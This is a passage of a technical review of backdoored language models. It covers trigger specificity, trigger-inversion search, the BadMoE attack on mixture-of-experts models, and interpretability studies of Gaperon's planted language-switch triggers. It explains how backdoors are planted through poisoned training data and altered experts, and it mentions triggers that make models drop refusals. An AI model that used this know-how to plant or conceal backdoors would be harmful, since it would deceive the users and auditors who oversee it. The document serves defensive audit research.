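# Backdoors that answer only to one exact trigger, and what defenders can recover by searching

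## What a trigger is, and what it means to look for one

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains or writes into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch in a corner of the picture. In a language model, it is usually a word or phrase, but it can also be a topic or a style of writing. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, or by downloading a public model, training it further and uploading the result.

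Many defences search for the trigger. The difficulty of the search depends on trigger specificity, meaning how narrowly the backdoor responds to the input it was built for. The defender has to find the exact phrase if nothing else sets off the backdoor, but otherwise can use any input that does. Inputs that activate the same internal parts of the model as the trigger are natural candidates.

### A small backdoor and how to measure it

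Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in the question, and the model learns to correct them. When someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it may be Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changes the desired answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima to the plain question, but it answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

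What the backdoored model does in the presence of the trigger is the target behaviour, here agreement with a wrong suggestion. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the general case as a model that follows one of two policies:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise,

where y is the output. Real models only approximate this. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and a working backdoor of Khilar's kind has an ASR near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, and an attack that wrecked it would alert the owner.

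The false activation rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the target behaviour appears. A high ASR means little without this rate. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, some of which stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present. Its strongest backdoor of this type in Gemma-3-12B had an ASR of 79%, but the model also complied with 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger.

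A low false activation rate is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks. Ordinary text rarely contains anything resembling the trigger, so a backdoor could have a rate of zero on ordinary text and still respond to many odd phrases that nobody tried. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BadMoE* that their own low rates do not rule out accidental activation in kinds of text they did not test.

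### Four inputs with the same effect

If an auditor finds a string that makes Khilar's model agree with wrong answers, it may be the exact trigger, "Quartz ledger:", or a near miss, which is a partial, reordered or slightly altered version such as "Quartz:" or "ledger Quartz:". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger often work, to a degree that varies by model. Training can make them less likely to work. Khilar also trained models on decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. The decoys were meant to expose detection methods that only detect that some prefix is special, but they presumably also teach the model to tell the trigger from the decoy.

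An alternative trigger is unlike the trained one but sets off the same backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In the model Llama-3.1-8B, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not in the pool, also produced the target behaviour, at rates of up to 97%. They conclude that the model had learned a broader category, prominent US politicians. These rates call for some caution, because in their sweep of a refusal backdoor on the same base model, the median unrelated token reached 53%. But the two names also sharply weakened the link between the model's refusal behaviour and the weights that carry it, an effect that is typical of planted triggers and that most of the unrelated high-scoring tokens did not have.

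An adversarial string is an input, found by optimisation, that forces a given output whether or not the model has a backdoor. A familiar example is a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Hughes and colleagues ran gradient-guided searches on their backdoored models and kept finding generic jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial strings and triggers work differently inside the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares an unknown trigger, a second trigger planted by the defender, and an optimised adversarial suffix, using only examples where all three led to closely similar answers. The two triggers changed the model's internal activity in ways that resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The comparison rests on only 16 examples, so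 it is suggestive at best. But similar outputs don't prove a shared cause, so an auditor who sees only the output cannot tell which kind of input produced it.

### What it means to activate the same components

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khilar's model splits "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and revises that list layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately. The model uses the final representation to compute the probability of each possible next token.

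*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an invented circuit to show how attention heads and feed-forward layers can perform different steps of a computation. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in a feed-forward layer detects the combination and makes "Prize" likely. Real backdoors can have a similar layout. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a backdoor in which attention heads in the early layers assemble the trigger and the last feed-forward layer converts the resulting signal into the target output.

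A component is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it alone causes the behaviour. Researchers test for both with activation patching, which overwrites part of the model's internal state during one run with values saved from another. To test necessity in the toy circuit, they would run the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwrite one component with its values from a run on random words. Overwriting either the head or the neuron makes "Prize" disappear, so both are necessary. To test sufficiency, they would run the model on random words and insert one component's values from the "Nobel Peace" run. Inserting the neuron's output produces "Prize", but inserting the head's output does not, because the neuron needs "Peace" as well as "Nobel".

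A component can be necessary without being sufficient. When either of two components can do the job alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment. This limit matters for backdoors because the trigger may be in a kind of prompt nobody has thought to test.

If an analyst identifies the components that a backdoor uses and finds a different phrase that also activates them, that phrase still might not fire the backdoor. The toy circuit suggests why. The head that copies the previous word is necessary for "Prize", but it copies in every sentence the model reads. "Nobel laureate" activates it just as "Nobel Peace" does, and "Prize" does not follow. But an input that drove the final neuron to the right value would produce "Prize" whatever its words were. Whether the new phrase fires the backdoor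 therefore depends largely on how far along the chain the shared components are. It also depends on what "activate" means, since a component can be fully active while carrying quite different content.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a trigger by searching for an input that produces the target behaviour. The defender takes n ordinary inputs x₁ to xₙ and a suspected target output y, and looks for the string z that gives the lowest average loss:

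minimise over z: (1/n) Σᵢ loss( f(xᵢ ⊕ z), y )

Here f is the model, xᵢ ⊕ z is the i-th input with z inserted, and the loss is small when the model's output is close to y. In Khilar's example, y would change from question to question because it is whatever answer the user suggested. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this objective for text classifiers in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. They minimize the loss separately for each label the classifier can give, assuming that it will fall much further for the attacker's label than for any other.

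Any string with a low loss counts as a solution to the formula, whether it is the planted trigger, an adversarial string, or a word that pushes the model towards y for ordinary reasons. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how badly this can mislead. They trained a small film-review classifier to label any review containing "Tell me seriously." as positive, and the trigger worked every time. When they then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

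The search space is also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of Khilar's model, there are 50,000⁴ possible four-token triggers, or about 6 × 10^18. A defender who could test a million of them every second would need some 200,000 years to test them all. Larger vocabularies allow even more triggers. Li and colleagues count more than 3 quadrillion candidates for only three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000.

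For images, gradients get around the problem of size. A gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a search can follow the slope downhill in small steps. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes an inversion method that learns the shape and content of an image patch this way while keeping the patch small. Text can't be changed in small steps, because no token lies halfway between "ledger" and "invoice". Swapping one for the other is a large change to the input, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to its effect on the loss.

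Gradients still help a little. *AutoPrompt* (2020) uses them to estimate the effect of replacing a given token with each word in the vocabulary, and keeps a shortlist of the most promising replacements, which the search can then check by running the model. Shen and colleagues instead let the search blend tokens, so that a candidate can be a weighted average of all 30,522 entries in a model's dictionary. This allows small steps again, but it produces blends that achieve a low loss and don't correspond to any word. Forcing the blend towards a single token brings back real words, but makes the loss surface uneven, with many places where the search can get stuck. Their method tightens the constraint gradually and loosens it when the search gets stuck.

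Another shortcut is to build the trigger up piece by piece. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) rank single tokens, keep the best twenty, extend each by one token, and repeat. If each new token goes at the end, searching for a four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about three million trials, which is manageable. But the shortcut works only if part of the trigger has a measurable effect. If a backdoor gave no response until the phrase was complete, the first ranking would be noise.

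### Why specificity matters to the defender

If a share p of all candidate strings activates the backdoor, a defender who draws candidates at random needs about 1/p attempts on average. That is infeasible if only one string in 6 × 10^18 works, but feasible if one in a million does. With a loose backdoor, partial guesses also tend to have some effect, which piecewise search relies on. Detection does not require the attacker's exact phrase either, since Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a partial reconstruction is often enough to expose a compromised model.

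But a defender who wants to block the trigger in live use needs to know what the attacker will actually type, and may not be able to learn that from a substitute. And when too many strings work, finding one no longer identifies anything. In one of the ToxScreen models, a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen tokens changed the verdict on a harmful prompt from "unsafe" to "safe". Hughes and colleagues regard such general weakness as itself a warning sign, which seems fair, but the defender learns little about the trigger from it.

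### What the defender has to work with

Published methods differ widely in what the defender has to work with, which may include the model's weights, a clean reference model for comparison, sample data, or knowledge of the target behaviour. A method's success rate means little unless the reader knows which of these the defender had.

| Work | Weights | Clean reference model | Sample data | Target behaviour known |
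|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | yes | only to set a detection threshold | small clean set | no, tries every label |
| Li and colleagues, *CSO-LLM* | yes | no | small clean set | no, tries every label |
| Hughes and colleagues | yes | no | test prompts, no training data | yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | yes | no | generic prompts | no |
| Khilar | yes, without running the model | base model and a few clean variants | none | no |

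A clean reference model is the most convenient of these and perhaps the least realistic. Li and colleagues note in *CSO-LLM* that a defender who had a clean model for the task could simply use it. Defenders more often have the weights, since anyone can download an open model, but having them doesn't guarantee that a search will find the trigger. An attacker who uses cryptography to construct the weights directly can, in some settings, hide a trigger from every efficient search.

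The sharpest disagreement is over whether defenders need to know the target behaviour, meaning what the attacker wants the model to do. In a companion post to their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defence is impossible without this knowledge. Their example is the instruction "Respond Spanish:", which switches a model into another language much as a trigger would. Models have a nearly endless supply of such harmless switches, and a search for any conditional behaviour would turn up too many of them to be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues nonetheless report recovering working triggers without knowing the target behaviour, by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The claim of impossibility is therefore too strong, but it remains a serious objection to methods that rely only on the inversion objective, because that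 objective needs a target y before the search can begin.

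## BadMoE: activating the same experts does not fire the backdoor

In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace", a phrase could activate a necessary component without producing the output. Researchers can test the same point in a real backdoor using BadMoE, an attack that Wang and colleagues built for mixture-of-experts models. The components of these models are separate blocks, called experts, so researchers can record which experts each token uses, switch one off, or send a token through experts it would not normally use.

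### How a mixture-of-experts model handles a token

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has several such blocks per layer, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Mixtral, an open MoE model, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for any one token.

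The router works from the token's hidden representation, u. It computes a score hᵢ(u) for each expert i by checking how far u points in a direction it has learned for that expert. In the standard form, which *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) also uses, a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ(u) = exp(hᵢ(u)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(u))

The layer then runs u through the experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs in proportion to those weights:

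y(u) = Σᵢ gᵢ(u) Eᵢ(u), summed over the selected experts,

where Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i. An expert's contribution thus depends on the weight the router gives it and on what the expert computes from the token.

Wang and colleagues attacked three open models that differ in how finely they divide the work.

| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
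| Mixtral | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 27 | 64, plus 2 that process every token | 6 |

Routers choose experts based more on the token itself than on the text around it, according to earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite. A given word therefore tends to reach the same experts wherever it appears. This helps an attacker, who cannot always control what surrounds the trigger.

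### What BadMoE changes

The attacker starts from a public model and a task, such as sorting news stories by topic. In one layer, the attacker picks two experts that the model seldom uses for the task and a two-token phrase that the router sends to them. Training then links the phrase to a fixed output. In the news task, the model labels any story containing the phrase as "Sports". In a summarisation task, it outputs a refusal instead of a summary.

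The training data also include clean examples with correct answers, so that the model still performs its normal task. Training changes the two experts and, in the April 2025 version of the paper, also the attention layers. It does not change the router or the other experts in that layer. The two experts are a very small part of the model, since Mixtral has 256 experts in total and OLMoE has 1,024.

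In the April version, Wang and colleagues tried the attack on six tasks in each of the three models. The ASR was above 85% in 17 of the 18 combinations and 74% in the other, question answering in Mixtral. Clean accuracy on the classification tasks stayed close to that of models with ordinary backdoors.

The first version had "Infecting Dormant Experts" in its title, and the revised one uses "Task-Underutilized Experts". The new wording is more accurate, because an altered expert that is inactive when the model processes film reviews may be active on other text.

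### Switching the experts off, and sending clean text through them

To find out what the two experts do, Wang and colleagues ran each backdoored model on 200 inputs under several conditions. The table gives the number of inputs on which the target behaviour appeared.

| Condition | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, no intervention | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Trigger present, the two altered experts restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
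| Trigger present, the two altered experts silenced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trigger, inputs forced through the two altered experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the two altered experts is a better test of whether they are necessary than silencing them. Silencing an expert also removes whatever useful work it did before the attack, so the backdoor might fail only because the model is damaged, whereas restoring it undoes only the attack's changes to it. The backdoor kept working when Wang and colleagues restored or silenced other experts instead, so not just any disturbance breaks it, and the two altered experts are necessary.

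This could have turned out differently, because attention layers can carry a backdoor on their own. In the April experiments, an ordinary backdoor that changed only the attention layers reached an ASR of 93% on the news task in Mixtral and 82% in OLMoE. If the models in the intervention test had the same kind of training, their attention layers could have learned the whole backdoor, and restoring two experts would have made little difference.

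The attention layers may also contribute to the backdoor. The April version plots hidden representations at the last token of the input, taken from the layer with the altered experts. They shift clearly when the trigger is present, and Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to the altered experts. But an expert changes only the token it is processing, and other positions can pick up that change only through attention in a later layer. Unless the last token itself passes through the altered experts, the shift at that position must have started earlier in the model, possibly in the retrained attention layers.

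The last row of the table shows whether activating the two altered experts is enough to fire the backdoor. Clean inputs went through the same two experts as the trigger, and the target behaviour appeared in 0 of 200 cases. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, still far below the 98% or more that the trigger achieves. The result is especially striking in Mixtral, where each token uses only two of the eight experts, so a token that goes to both altered experts gets nothing from the other six.

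The sufficiency test for the "Nobel Peace" circuit copied a component's output from one run into another. Forced routing instead makes the experts compute their own output from a clean token, so it shows that using the experts is not enough to fire the backdoor. Copying the output they produce for the trigger into a clean run may well be enough, but forced routing does not test this.

### Why reaching the experts is not enough

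The revised version of the paper explains the attack through a limit on how much two altered experts can change a layer's output. Call the set of altered experts S, and let Δᵢ(u) be the update to expert i, meaning the difference between its output after the attack and its original output for the same u. If u and the router's weights stay fixed, the layer's output changes by

change(u) = Σ gᵢ(u) Δᵢ(u), summed over the experts in S.

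The size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes. Replacing each update with the largest one can only raise the total further, which gives the bound:

size of change(u) ≤ m(u) × (largest size of Δᵢ(u) among the experts in S),

where m(u) = Σ gᵢ(u), again over S, is the routing mass, the total weight that the router gives to the altered experts.

If the routing mass is zero, the altered experts cannot affect that layer's output, so the attacker needs a trigger that the router sends to them. Routing mass makes no difference when the updates are zero, as they are after restoration. Forced routing increases m(u), but this only raises the upper bound on the change in that layer's output. The actual change can still be tiny, because the update Δᵢ(u) also depends on u and forced routing does not make it large.

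The bound also covers only one layer. Even a large change in that layer's output produces the target behaviour only if it points in a direction that later layers turn into that behaviour. An unrelated phrase could therefore change an expert's output considerably without changing the final answer.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that clean tokens sometimes reach the two experts without being forced there, and that the experts' output is larger on triggered prompts.

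The April experiments with reworded instructions also offer indirect evidence. When Wang and colleagues changed the prompt around the news stories but kept the same trigger, the ASR in Mixtral fell by about 25 points, to 75%. If routing depends mainly on the token, the trigger probably still reached its experts in many of the failed cases, so the failure would have come after the routing step. However, the same kind of rewording on film reviews lowered the ASR by less than two points.

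### A worked example in two dimensions

An invented example makes the difference between routing and reading easier to see. Its numbers come from no experiment. Suppose a token's hidden representation has only two numbers, u = (u₁, u₂), and a layer has two experts, A and B. The attacker has altered A. The router gives A a score of u₁ and B a score of 0, so the weight on A is

g(u) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + 1).

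The router does not use u₂, but the update made to A in training depends only on u₂. Its size is u₂ − 1 when u₂ is above 1, and zero otherwise. Both experts run on every token, and later layers produce the target behaviour when this layer's output changes by more than 1.

| Input | u | Weight on A | Size of A's update | Change in output | Backdoor fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (2, 3) | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 | yes |
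| Another phrase with the same router score | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Clean token | (−2, 0) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Clean token forced through A | (−2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Phrase that A would respond to but the router sends elsewhere | (−2, 3) | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | no |

The router handles the trigger and the other phrase identically, but only the trigger fires the backdoor, because expert A responds to a number that the router never uses and only the trigger scores on it. A defender who watched only the routing would therefore miss the difference. The forced clean token doesn't score on that number either, so it fails to fire the backdoor even with all the weight on A.

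Real hidden representations have thousands of dimensions, so the router and the expert could easily respond to different ones. That makes the separation plausible in BadMoE, although the interventions don't identify which direction the real experts respond to.

Other phrases could also fire the backdoor in this example. A phrase at (2, 2.5) would get the same weight on A and an update of 1.5, for a change of about 1.32, which is enough to fire it. So would any phrase with u₁ = 2 and u₂ above roughly 2.14, provided that real phrases exist in that region. A phrase that shares the trigger's route may or may not fire the backdoor, and the example gives no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

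### A trigger that took the same route before the attack

In a different experiment on OLMoE, the trigger itself reached an expert without effect. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* froze all the experts and trained only the router on data that included triggered examples. The model learned to produce the target behaviour on about 99.8% of triggered inputs and kept its accuracy on clean ones.

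They then looked in each layer for the expert that was activated unusually often by inputs containing the trigger, and masked it. The rate fell to about 23%, averaged over eight training runs. Masking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the drop came from a single expert in layer 2.

The researchers also examined routing without the contaminated training. The model already routed the trigger through that expert, but this did not drive the output until training changed the effect of that routing. This agrees with BadMoE's forced-routing result and avoids one of its weaknesses, since the tokens followed their normal path instead of being forced onto another.

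BadMoE leaves the router alone and teaches two experts to respond to the trigger, whereas with frozen experts the change has to lie in the router, for instance in how much weight it gives each expert or which experts it selects in other layers. Because no expert has learned to respond to the trigger in particular, a substitute phrase that received the same routing throughout the model might be more likely to fire such a backdoor than to fire BadMoE's, though this is speculative. The remaining 23% also suggests that the trigger can take effect without the masked experts.

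An attack can depend heavily on routing even when routing alone is not sufficient. BadSwitch, the attack in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, restricts routing to a chosen set of experts, and its success rate was low when Wang and colleagues ran it without that restriction.

### How the altered experts treat ordinary text

Forced routing is artificial, but text can also reach the altered experts by itself. Wang and colleagues tested the backdoored models on tasks unrelated to the backdoor. In one case, the two altered experts were the most used ones on a summarisation task, and the summaries showed no visible harm.

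This is good evidence that the experts still work normally on ordinary tokens. It also goes beyond forced routing, because the router selected the experts without being forced. However, ROUGE-1, the usual score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. It would drop sharply if the model started answering with a single label or a refusal, but a slight shift in tone, such as more cheerful summaries, could go unnoticed.

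Results on unrelated tasks were sometimes worse. In the April version, backdoors planted for film reviews lowered accuracy on sorting Amazon products by about 5 points in Mixtral and 10 points in OLMoE. Most of the ordinary backdoors in the same comparison lowered it more, by up to 40 points, so the altered experts are not clearly the cause. Training any model narrowly on film reviews may make it worse at sorting products.

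Wang and colleagues also counted false activations on 2,464 inputs without the trigger, and found 0, 0 and 1 in the three models. One false activation is a rate of 0.04%, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%. Someone using the model normally would almost never activate the backdoor by accident.

The count covers only ordinary text, though, and leaves out nearly all the phrases a trigger search could try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. Even if each of the 2,464 inputs contained a hundred different pairs of adjacent tokens, the test would cover only about one phrase in ten thousand. If one phrase in a million set off the backdoor, 2,500 phrases would work, and the test would probably miss them all.

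### Whether another phrase could still work

The direct test would be to take other phrases that the router sends to the two altered experts with about as much weight as the trigger, insert them into clean inputs, and count how often the target behaviour appears. Running the same inputs through the model as it was before the attack would show which phrases push it towards the target output even without the backdoor.

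Neither the April version nor the revised one reports such a test. The interventions show that routing arbitrary clean text to the experts is not enough to fire the backdoor, but another phrase with the trigger's routing might still fire it.

In the April version, Wang and colleagues replaced their chosen trigger on the news task with the rare word "tq" while keeping the same two experts, and the ASR was still 96% in Mixtral and 89% in OLMoE. They must have trained new models with "tq" as the trigger, because clean accuracy also changed, from 92.38% to 92.12% in Mixtral and from 93.00% to 92.50% in OLMoE. Clean accuracy is measured without a trigger, so it would have stayed the same if they had only typed "tq" into the models trained on the original trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether "tq" fires a backdoor trained on a different trigger.

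The experiment therefore tests which phrases an attacker can use, and provides little evidence about which phrases would set off an existing backdoor. It suggests careful routing gives a modest advantage on this task, since the attention-only backdoor, which also used a rare word, was only a few points behind.

There are many phrases to try. Mixtral's eight experts form 28 pairs. If routing spread a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens evenly over those pairs, about 1,800 tokens would go to the two altered experts in a given layer, and over three million two-token phrases would follow the same route as the trigger. The true number could be much smaller, since the attacker picks experts that the task seldom uses. But those experts may still receive many tokens from other languages, code or rare names. Most of these phrases would never appear in the task's clean inputs.

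BadMoE's training gives some reason to expect that a few other phrases that activate the same experts would also fire the backdoor. Training rewards the model for answering correctly on clean examples and for producing the target output on triggered ones. It includes no phrases that share the trigger's route but should have no effect, so it has nothing like Khilar's decoys. The task also seldom uses the two experts, so they process relatively few clean tokens from which to learn when not to fire the backdoor. Such an expert could meet the training objective with a fairly crude test for the trigger, one that other unusual phrases would also pass.

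The forced-routing result is the best argument on the other side. Forced routing sent the experts many tokens that they would rarely have received in training, and they did not produce the target behaviour once in 600 inputs across the three models. An expert that had learned to push every token towards the target would have produced that behaviour immediately. The experts have evidently learned to respond to something about the trigger, rather than to any token they receive.

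It remains unknown how closely a phrase must match the trigger, beyond activating the same experts, to fire the backdoor. Ordinary task text may be easy to distinguish from the trigger, but a phrase chosen to resemble the trigger inside the model could be much harder to distinguish. On present evidence, most phrases that activate the same experts probably would not fire the backdoor, though some might.

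### What a defender can do with the routing

A defender might try to shorten a trigger search by running each token through the model, noting which experts it reaches, and testing only phrases whose tokens go to suspicious experts. If Mixtral routed tokens evenly across its 28 possible pairs of experts, restricting both tokens to one pair would cut the number of two-token phrases by a factor of 28 × 28, or 784.

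But the defender would first have to know where the altered experts are. With 28 pairs in each of 32 layers, there are 896 pairs to check, and a defender who searched them all would gain nothing from the shortcut. If the original model is public, the defender could start by comparing its weights with those of the suspect copy, although ordinary fine-tuning can change experts too.

Counting how often the model uses each expert is unlikely to reveal the altered ones. In the April version, Wang and colleagues considered an extreme case in which every input contained the trigger, and the altered experts were still used less than the median expert. The trigger is only two tokens long, and every other token goes to its usual experts.

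Once the defender has found the experts, the search should measure their output as well as the routing. In the worked example, A had the same weight for the trigger and the harmless phrase, but the size of its update differed. Wang and colleagues found that the experts' output is larger on triggered prompts, which suggests that a similar signal exists in real models. A search could rank candidates by output size, then run the most promising ones to see whether the target behaviour appears. Running them is necessary because a large output may point in a direction that later layers ignore.

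No one has shown that such a search works on BadMoE. BAIT, a published inversion method that does not use routing, failed on it. A defender who has located the two experts may not need the trigger, since disabling the experts or routing tokens around them can stop the backdoor.

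## Where a model recognises its trigger: the Gaperon and BadEngram studies

Forcing clean text through BadMoE's altered experts never activated the backdoor. In Gaperon, a family of language models, amplifying one internal signal switched the output from English to French on most clean prompts, as if the trigger were present. These results are compatible because a backdoored model has to recognise its trigger and then produce the target behaviour, and different components can handle each step. Activating the components that produce the behaviour may be enough to cause it, but a substitute phrase also has to activate the components that recognise the trigger.

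### The Gaperon models and their triggers

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released English-French models in which they had planted harmless backdoors for others to study. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The models learned both triggers during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Trigger phrases made up less than 0.01% of that text, yet the attack success rate is high in all three model sizes.

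| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (later studies call it 1B) | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion (8B) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion (24B) | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Three later studies examined the internals of these models. All three come from the Inria group in Paris that helped build Gaperon, so they are not independent checks on one another.

### Which attention heads the trigger uses

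Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that process the trigger. For each real trigger they made ten fake ones, Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. They then took the average output of one attention head on prompts with the real trigger, inserted it into a run with a fake trigger, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became:

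Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head's output from real-trigger runs) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the French continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information that separates the real trigger from the fake one and pushes the output towards French.

They repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing prompts written in French with prompts written in English. This identified the heads that normally encode the output language. For each comparison they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of different items in both together:

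J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A contains heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B contains heads 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct heads, so J is 0.33. Two sets of ten heads that share five have the same J, since 5/15 is also 0.33.

Across the three models and two languages, the index of overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten would average less than 0.01. The models also use many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the backdoor.

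Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over language components the model already had rather than forming a new circuit. This is convincing for how the model produces French, but it can't be true of how it recognises the trigger. Nothing in ordinary training would make a model treat one Latin phrase differently from ten similar ones, so it must have learned something new to tell them apart. Their layer-by-layer patching supports this. The difference between real and fake triggers appears within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, whereas the highest-ranked trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the last third.

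The shared heads may not be necessary for the French trigger. Disabling them made German continuations harder for the models to predict, but had almost no effect on French ones in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models have several ways of controlling French output because they were trained on so much French text.

### Following the French trigger through the 8B model

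Ranking single heads would miss a recogniser that divides its work among many of them. Kulumba and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, therefore followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. Their measure is the logit difference (LD), the average score the model gives to a set of typical French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. They corrupted the trigger by replacing its tokens' representations with random noise, restored one part of the model at a time, and calculated

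recovery = 100 × (LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD with trigger − LD corrupted).

The typical LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise. A patch that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover 4.0 points of the 6.4-point gap, or about 62%.

The trigger has nine tokens, three per word. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads carry information from these tokens to the last position of the input, where the model predicts the next token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20% to 25%. This explains how a list of the ten most influential heads in the whole model could omit the recogniser.

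Kulumba and colleagues also studied these early heads by rearranging the trigger. When they shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. When they reordered the words but kept each one whole, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except in full reverse order, where it worked 70% of the time. They infer that the heads first combine tokens into words and then add up the words' contributions, so word order shouldn't matter. The weaker result for the reversed phrase suggests that position still matters somewhat.

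From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and no feed-forward layer adds to it. To see what form the signal takes, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell French from English using the model's internal values. The probe identified ordinary French text in every layer, but it classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the end. Overwriting the last position in any layer still removed about 95% or more of the push towards French, so the signal was present throughout in a form the probe could not detect.

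Kulumba and colleagues describe this as a separate subspace, meaning that the signal lies along directions at right angles to the one that normally distinguishes French from English. The geometry is less certain than this suggests, because they found no stable French–English direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. It is safer to conclude only that probes trained on 30 pairs of ordinary sentences miss the signal.

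The last layer's feed-forward block turns the signal into high scores for French tokens, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22% on average, though its share varies widely between prompts. The last layer handles ordinary French in the same way.

The dependence on a single position is partly unsurprising, because the model always predicts the next token from the last position, and damaging that position late in the network would disrupt almost any behaviour. Overwriting it at layer 5 also stopped the switch. This early-layer result is more informative, because it indicates that later layers cannot rebuild the signal from the trigger's other tokens.

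### How shared machinery can have its own recogniser

A prompt written in French uses the same late language heads and last feed-forward block as the trigger, and the model also continues in French. But the prompt does not fire the backdoor, because it does not contain the Latin phrase that the early heads assemble.

A defender can easily find inputs that activate the late components, but they are nearly useless because every French sentence does so. A true substitute for the trigger would have to make the early heads write a similar signal at the last position. Reordered versions of the trigger phrase evidently do this. We don't know whether an unrelated phrase could, because the only others tested were fake triggers used as controls, which weren't chosen to imitate the signal.

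### Turning features off and on

Overwriting a whole position is a crude intervention, because the position carries everything the model needs for its next prediction. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal values x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

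x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

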